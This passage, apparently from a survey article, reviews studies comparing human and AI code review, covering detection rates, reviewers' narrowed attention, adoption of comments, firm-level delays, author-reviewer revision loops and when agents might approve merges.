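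McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a contractor looked again, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. But CriticGPT was good at picking out answers to recheck, which is useful to a team with little time for second reviews.

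The programs were short, and the critic couldn't open other files, so the experiment didn't test whether it could catch bugs that require looking elsewhere in the repository, such as the order export's dependence on a private billing table.

### The same pull requests, reviewed twice

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compares human reviews with GPT-4 Turbo's on real pull requests from Java and Python projects. The researchers collected 739 comments by human reviewers and discarded 292 that recommended nothing, such as thanks, which left 447 comments on 179 pull requests. GPT-4 Turbo, already more than two years old when the paper appeared, reviewed each file that had received one of these comments, using the original file and the diff. The researchers then compared its findings with the human ones by hand.

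The model raised about 2.4 times as many issues as the human reviewers but matched only 10% of theirs. The match rate did not depend on the type of issue, so the model did not reliably agree with people on any category, such as renaming or restructuring. Showing the model all the files in the pull request lowered the match rate.

The 10% alone understates the model's usefulness. Two of the researchers read 292 of its unmatched comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful. If that share held for all 1,189, the model made roughly 475 worthwhile comments that no human reviewer had made, slightly more than the human reviewers' entire list. Only 101 of the model's comments matched a human one, so by this estimate the human reviewers had raised fewer than one in five of its worthwhile points. They would have scored nearly as badly on a benchmark built from the model's findings.

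These totals are rough. A comment counted as "meaningful" if it deserved the developer's consideration, even if it didn't identify a defect, and the researchers disagreed on many labels. The other 60% of the unmatched comments, around 700, would have wasted somebody's time. Crupi and colleagues conclude that a team should use such a reviewer in addition to human review and shouldn't expect to save time, because people would still have to read the code and also check the model's comments.

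The c-CRAB results from March 2026 showed that the overlap between model and human reviews is still small with newer tools. Human reviewers make only a few of the many comments they could make, so part of the difference may come from what humans and models report rather than what they can detect.

### Where each does better

Cate's audit breaks the findings down by type. The repository already had AI review bots, so the figures cover findings from people alone and from people and bots combined.

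| Kind of problem | Raised by people | Raised by people or bots |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as faults in concurrency or metrics | 43% | 75% |
| Style | 22% | 32% |
| Missing tests | 9% | 14% |
| Problems that an automatic check could catch | 5% | 10% |

Model reviewers added most on judgement problems, the category that sounds most suited to humans. Human reviewers missed more than half of these problems, and the model reviewers caught over half of those misses. Even together, they did badly on missing tests and mechanical problems, for which a script would be cheaper and more reliable than either.

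The judgement figures are probably too high. Cate's agents derived the checks from these reviewers' comments and could see the review history while applying them, so they may have been more likely to record problems that someone had raised. Agents also simulated the automatic checks instead of running them. The study covers only one team, which was chosen partly because its members differed in skill and in how much they used AI.

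There are no equally direct figures for security or scalability. In the coupling experiment by Saad and colleagues, experienced people were better than small models at searching for tightly coupled classes, but both did poorly. The evidence is consistent with models being better at checking every line equally thoroughly, covering more libraries than any one developer knows, and avoiding the fatigue that affects people after two hours. Human reviewers seem to raise fewer false alarms, and they know things about the program and its users that nobody has written down.

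Developers also act on human suggestions far more often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions by human reviewers and 16.6% of those by AI agents. When adopted, the agents' suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did. The adoption rates aren't a reliable comparison of how often people and agents were right, because a human reviewer can usually withhold approval until the author responds, and people and agents weren't necessarily reviewing the same changes.

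### When people start from a model's review

If people and models notice different things, a person who reads a model's review and then the code ought to find more than either alone. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in twelve small programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs, and avoided anything as obvious as a crash. They analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

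- **Manual:** the developer started from nothing.
- **Automated:** the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could edit it.
- **Comprehensive:** the developer started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and presented it as automatic.

| | Manual | Automated | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
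| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from those reviews added very few more. These developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. Their reviews were longer than the manual ones, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale of 1 to 3, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones.

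The formula for two readers shows how much these developers may have lost. If ChatGPT misses 58% of the issues and a person working alone misses 50%, and their misses are independent, both miss 29%. Together they should find 71%. To end up at 50% without any change in the person's behaviour, the correlation between their misses would have to be about 0.85, which seems too high for two such different readers. (The calculation mixes an average with medians, so it is only approximate.)

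Tufano and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged, while those who reviewed the same program manually commented on different parts from one another. In one number-conversion program, three manual reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, compared with three such issues from the three reviewers who had ChatGPT's help.

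The study is small. The estimated effect of the automated review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have doubled or halved those odds. The evidence for a shift in attention is stronger than the evidence that the review had no effect on detection.

Neither kind of model review saved time, even when it was perfect. The developers didn't know that every comment was correct, so they had to read each one, find the code and decide whether the comment was right, which took about as long as looking for problems themselves.

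### Why a colleague's comment may do less harm

An earlier experiment had a more reassuring result. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed a change, and some of them could see an existing comment about a bug. The comment didn't distract them from other types of bug, although the researchers had expected it to. When it pointed out a missing value passed to a function, which developers don't normally check for, developers who saw it were much more likely to find a second bug of that type. For the other three bugs tested, the comment made no detectable difference.

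The two results are compatible because the reviewers started with different material and had different tasks. Spadini and colleagues asked people to review code that already had one comment about one bug. That obviously isn't a complete review, so a developer who reads it knows there is more to check. Tufano and colleagues gave people a ChatGPT review to finish, and those reviews raised about nine issues each, so they may have looked complete. A review agent that posts one or two findings may therefore distract people less than one that posts a long report with a summary.

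Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the person has submitted their own. This keeps the two reviews independent, and the person can still use the model's findings before the change is merged. However, the person still has to read the whole change, and developers may not like this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools in a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed the model's review at the start and one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to see the review first, which is the arrangement most likely to narrow their attention, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

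How much that matters depends on the model. GPT-4 found 42% of the planted issues, whereas the best models on SecPRBench in late 2026 found about 75% of the vulnerabilities. If a person independently caught half of what such a model missed, the total would rise to 87.5%, but it would stay near 75% if the person looked only at the flagged lines. That loss of 12.5 points is smaller than the 21 points in the GPT-4 experiment, but the missed defects would be ones the best available model can't detect.

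Model output can also add to reviewers' work. Meta built a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches for the code's author. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches, because reviewers felt obliged to check them as well as the code. The slowdown disappeared once Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view.

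### Attention to code that agents wrote

People may also read code differently when they believe a model wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this with eye tracking. The researchers planted faults in human-written code from before October 2021 and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Other participants saw the same passages without the label. As the title indicates, the label made people spend more time on the code but didn't change how closely they scrutinised it.

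That experiment covered a first encounter, and reviewers' habits may change with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period.

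The paper interprets this as habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to approving. But reviewers might instead have learned which of an agent's mistakes to worry about, or learned to give it tasks it handles well. The data can't distinguish these explanations because nobody counted the defects reviewers missed. Even so, reviewers with a growing queue who comment less and approve more are a poor safeguard against rare mistakes, and a report of no defects from a review agent would give them another reason to approve.

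### Whether people should still review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people can't keep up with the code that agents produce, that their approval provides no real assurance, and that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. It proposes that an independent agent review agents' code, with a person stepping in only when the reviewing agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

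The first two points have some support. One person finds only around a fifth of a team's recurring problems, so an agent doesn't need to find many to match a single reviewer, and in 2024 CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers did. The claim about every purpose is weaker. An agent can answer questions about the billing module, but developers only ask if they know there is something to ask about. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines open-source projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer and suggests that it may discourage people from taking part directly and make it less clear who is responsible for the code.

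Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) favoured combining AI and human review so that people can concentrate on important, high-level concerns, but they worried about relying on AI too much. Tufano's experiment partly supports that worry, because reviewers whose attention follows the model's comments won't turn to high-level concerns by themselves. A team could have reviewers answer a separate question, such as whether the change belongs in the program at all, before they open the model's review.

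The proposal to call in a person only when the agent is uncertain can miss defects that the agent overlooks. An agent that doesn't notice the order export's missing ownership check would have no reason to be uncertain, so it wouldn't call in a person. The risk threshold would have to catch the change, for example through a rule that a person reads every new endpoint that returns customers' data.

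## What review changes in the code that is merged

A review comment helps a program's users only if it improves the merged code. For that to happen, the finding must be right, the author must act on it, and the revision must work. Any of these can fail, as three comments on the order export show.

| Finding | Is it right? | Does the author act on it? | Is the code better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export reads billing's private table | Yes | No, because the release is due that afternoon | No |
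| An order with no items will show its total as "None" | No, because the checkout rejects empty orders | Yes, by adding a check for a case that never occurs | No |
| The loop sends a query for every order | Yes | Yes, with one query that joins orders, items and the billing ledger | No, because an order paid in two instalments now shows double its total |

In the last row, the export is now fast but wrong, and its tests would still pass if every test order had a single payment. Most benchmarks in earlier sections measure whether findings are correct. Studies of reviewers in everyday use mostly measure whether code authors act on the findings, and very few measure whether the code improves.

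### How often authors act on comments

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, requires another person to review every code change. It also runs its own review agent, RovoDev, which posted more than 54,000 comments in over 1,900 internal repositories in a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.7% of the agent's comments led to code changes, compared with 44.45% of comments by people.

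Developers act on a high share of RovoDev's comments partly because Atlassian designed the tool to post comments they would act on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the comments, and GPT-4o mini discards those that don't fit the change. A small model called ModernBERT then drops comments that developers are unlikely to act on. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labelled with whether a code change had followed. A filter like this could learn to keep comments that are easy to address, such as one about a missing error message, and drop those that are harder, such as one about a billing table that would require talking to another team.

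The median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% with RovoDev, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. RovoDev may have already raised the obvious points. But people may also have read the code less closely once it had a review, as the developers who started from ChatGPT's review seem to have done in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

In an older trial, described in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers acted on a higher share of the review bot's comments, 73.8%, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. One project slowed from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes, while another sped up from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. Speed is a poor measure of a reviewer's value because a review that leads to useful revisions can easily delay a merge.

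Developers on public GitHub projects act on a far smaller share of AI review comments than of human ones. FeatBit's *Are AI Code Review Tools Better Than Human Reviewers*, an AI-written survey from May 2026, summarises a study of 16 AI review tools that run as automatic jobs on GitHub. In that study, developers addressed 60.0% of human comments, between 6.5% and 19.2% of comments from tools that respond to a specific block of changed lines, and at most 4.2% of comments from tools that comment on a whole file.

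Atlassian's AI comments did 87% as well as its human ones, while the best public tool did 32% as well. Some of this difference probably comes from Atlassian's filter and from the review guidelines and Jira task descriptions that RovoDev receives. Length may matter too. In the public study, authors were more likely to act on comments that were concise, contained code and came from a review that somebody had requested. According to FeatBit, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that agents wrote 29.6 tokens of comment per line of code, compared with 4.1 for people.

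### A million pull requests, before and after AI review

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied whole reviews instead of individual comments. Their data covered 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, up to February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods, the first before AI review, the second starting with its first review by a language model, and the third starting with its first review by an agent that could fetch other files and run tools.

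The researchers measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand changed lines. For quality, they counted pull requests with at least one "review smell", a warning sign in the review process. The table compares the period when agents reviewed code with the period before AI review.

| How projects adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change in days | Change in pull requests with a smell |
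|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 points (not significant) |
| Early, with heavy use of language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) | +4.4 points |
| Quickly, once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 | +2.5 points (not significant) |

Decisions became faster in two of the groups, but quality, as measured by six review smells, improved in none. The smells are problems with how changes are submitted and reviewed, such as changes of more than 500 lines, missing descriptions and decisions that take over two days, and none is a defect in the code. The only smell that rose significantly was "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one agent review everything triggers this smell for every author, however good the agent is.

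The speed measure also has a weakness, because dividing by the size of the change makes large changes look faster. A 100-line change decided in one day scores ten days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change decided in two days scores two. In the two groups that became faster, pull requests with agent reviewers were more likely to be large, so some of the gain may come from the division. Some of the gain is probably real, since reviews started by an agent were also less likely to take more than two days.

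In most reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. One person said they could not reproduce the bug but called the change "very reasonable", and the project merged it. A team could see this as saving time or as barely reviewing the change.

Zhong and colleagues describe their results as associations. Comparing a project with its own past also captures the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. For example, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews by 669 developers became faster, less detailed and more permissive after their repositories started using coding agents, but it found the same trend among 228 developers in repositories without agents.

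### Slower reviews at firms with coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study by two Harvard economists, better separates the effect of coding agents from general trends. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted agents with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose the average review takes 20 hours at each of two firms. One adopts agents and its average rises to 32 hours, while the other doesn't and its average rises to 22. The method attributes ten of the first firm's 12 extra hours to the agents and the other two to a general trend.

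This comparison works only if the two firms would have changed in similar ways without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long legal checks, security checks and small trials take, which has little to do with how a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm could also change its review rules when it buys the agents.

In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed Jira tasks didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, puts the increase in time from opening a pull request to merging it at 49% and says formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%.

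A revision followed on 14 November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the revision covers 655 firms up to August 2026 and finds that time to approval rose by 56.1%, pull requests by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, though the last result is borderline. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) similarly concludes that human bottlenecks absorb much of the gain from AI coding before software reaches its users.

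The delay may have causes other than volume. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) points out that pull requests hadn't become larger, so the extra requests for changes suggest that the drafts were worse. It also suggests that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages. One of the 21 people interviewed for the Harvard paper described such a rule, which required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

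The Harvard study measures the effect of agents that write code and can't isolate the effect of agents that review it. In the November version, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools and the bottleneck remained, though the delay might have been longer without the tools.

The study's closest measure of the quality of merged code is bug reports per developer, which didn't change significantly even though there were a third more pull requests. Woodruff takes this as a sign that human reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending the code back. The longer reviews fit this explanation, but bug reports are a rough measure, and the paper has no data on outages.

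A company could measure a review agent's effect directly by turning it on for a random half of its pull requests and counting how many in each half later needed a bug fix. If 5% of pull requests normally introduce a bug and the agent lowers that to 4%, the company would need about 7,000 pull requests in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. GitHub used 1.4 million pull requests to test two of Copilot's review tiers. None of the studies above compared later bug fixes with and without an agent in this way, so there is no good estimate of how many bugs review agents keep out of merged code.

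### When the author model revises its own code

Some teams try to shorten the queue by having the author model respond to the review before a person sees the change. The loop usually works like this:

1. The author model writes the change and runs the tests.
2. The review agent reads the change and reports its findings.
3. The author model accepts or rejects each finding and revises the code.
4. The tests run again, and the review agent reads the new version.
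5. The loop ends if the change meets a stopping rule. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

Repeating review until the reviewer reports nothing can introduce defects into sound code, because a reviewer can nearly always find something to say. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 80% of sound changes. A sound change would then go through an average of five reviews and four needless revisions before the loop ended. If each revision had a 3% chance of breaking something, about 11% of these changes would end up with a new defect. A better rule ignores minor findings, allows two or three rounds at most and sends any remaining disagreement to a person.

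Revision also becomes riskier as author models improve. Let q be the share of changes that already work, g the share of failing changes that the loop repairs, and b the share of working changes that it breaks. The loop helps only if

(1 − q) × g > q × b

In an experiment by Xiang and colleagues, reviewers rewrote solutions to programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's failing solutions, which were 28% of the total, and broke 6% of the working ones, so more solutions worked after review. GPT-5.5 repaired 30% of Claude's failing solutions, which were only 9% of the total, and broke 12% of the working ones, so it broke more solutions than it repaired. When 90% of changes already work, a review loop improves the total only if it repairs failing changes at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks working ones.

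Much of the damage occurs when the author model accepts a finding because the reviewer states it confidently. Requiring a failing test before any edit helps prevent this. For the missing ownership check, a test that requests another customer's account fails on the original code, which confirms the finding. For the supposed "None" total, the author model would try to place an empty order through the checkout, find that the checkout rejects it, and dismiss the finding without changing the code. This works less well for maintainability defects because they don't affect what the code does today.

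The reviewer can also defer to the author model. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where review agents relied on misleading descriptions or code comments. In a loop, the author model could reject the ownership finding by claiming that another part of the program checks access, and the reviewer might accept the claim. The loop should therefore require the author model to cite the file and line that perform the check.

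### Shakhabov's trial

Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, found that one round of review and revision by recent models changed no test results on 12 past GitHub issues from five projects. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the code and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed it, or the reverse. The plan was to run each arrangement twice on every issue, for a total of 48 runs. Hidden tests checked the code before the review and again after the author model had responded.

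Forty runs finished. The code passed the tests both before and after the review in four of them, and failed both times in the other 36. Of the eight incomplete runs, five stopped because the reviewer's or author's response wasn't in the required format, and three stopped while the author was still working.

The reviewer in the trial saw a limited view of the diff, had one turn and no tools, and could write at most 800 tokens. The author model then had at most two turns to consider the findings and revise the code. All the model calls in the trial cost about $4, or 8 cents per run, while the median review on Copilot's Balanced tier costs $1.18.

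The tasks were an even bigger problem, because the models received only the title for nine of the 12 issues. The text was withheld because someone had edited it after the fix, and the edits might have given away the answer. None of the runs on these nine issues passed. A reviewer can't tell whether code meets a requirement that neither model has seen. Both models had also encountered all 12 issues in earlier pilot runs, which could have made the tasks easier, though the pass rate suggests it didn't help much.

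That leaves three issues with a proper description. Of their ten completed runs, four passed and six failed, so the review had only six realistic chances to fix failing code. It fixed none, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39% if the attempts were independent. Repeated runs on the same issues aren't independent, so that upper limit could be higher.

The pass-or-fail measure also misses most of what a review is for. With its original three tests, the order export would have passed before and after the review, even if the reviewer had found all three defects and the author model had fixed them. Shakhabov acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that AI review is useless. The trial suggests, unsurprisingly, that a brief review by a model without tools won't fix code written from a one-line description.

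Review loops have done better when the reviewer was strong, as when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, or when the loop brought in new information. Cuadron and Gupta's agents learned whether hidden tests had failed, and the evaluator in Anthropic's application-building experiment could use the running program. Shakhabov's reviewer had neither advantage.

### Advising, blocking and approving

A review agent can advise the author, block a merge until somebody deals with its findings, or approve a change so that no person has to read it. Atlassian uses RovoDev only to advise and leaves final decisions to people.

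The argument for letting review block a merge is that authors can ignore advice. Most of RovoDev's comments led to no change, and some of them were presumably right. But false alarms would then block sound code, and authors in a hurry may make needless edits to get past the block. A compromise is to let the author lift the block by giving a reason. If the order export were for support staff, who may open any account, the author could explain that in one sentence. When the author is a model that could write the reason, a person should have to accept it.

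Approval is riskier because a missed defect goes straight into the program. Yang, He and colleagues tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests that each contained a bug somebody later fixed, drawn from 98 open-source projects. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Copilot's command-line tool, identified the bug in its first five comments for 71.9% of the pull requests. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

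Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after merging, so an agent could have stopped many of the bugs that human reviewers let through. But it missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and a project that replaced its reviewers with this agent would have merged those. The agents did considerably worse on 800 pull requests from a large company's private repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

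The case for automatic approval is strongest where human reviewers are the bottleneck. At the firms in the Harvard study, someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a firm can't add capacity just by hiring. The economists' model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These forecasts are a reason to make review faster, but they don't show that an agent's approval is as good as a person's. Woodruff warns that time to approval also falls when a team just lowers its standards.

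Many projects already merge agents' code without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. Of these, 44.3% had no human review. The median pull request by OpenAI's Codex took 11 minutes to merge.

Whether a person should also read a change depends on what that reading is likely to prevent. It is worth the time if

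d × m × c × L > T

where d is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, m is the chance that the agent misses it, c is the chance that a person then catches it, L is the number of hours the defect would cost, and T is the number of hours the person spends reading. Suppose m and c are both 30% and reading takes half an hour. For a correction to a help page, with a 0.1% chance of a defect that costs two hours, the expected saving is less than a second. For a new endpoint that returns customers' data, with a 5% chance of a defect that costs 400 hours, it is 1.8 hours. These figures are invented, but the two results are so far apart that a team doesn't need precise ones to treat the changes differently.

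*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes having a model review every change and a person decide which ones also need human review. The person should base that decision on the type of change and the data it touches, since a clean report may only mean that the model missed something.

A team that lets an agent approve changes can have people read a random sample of the approved ones. If they read 60 and find no serious defects, the share of all approved changes with serious defects could still be as high as 5%, or higher if the readers missed some.
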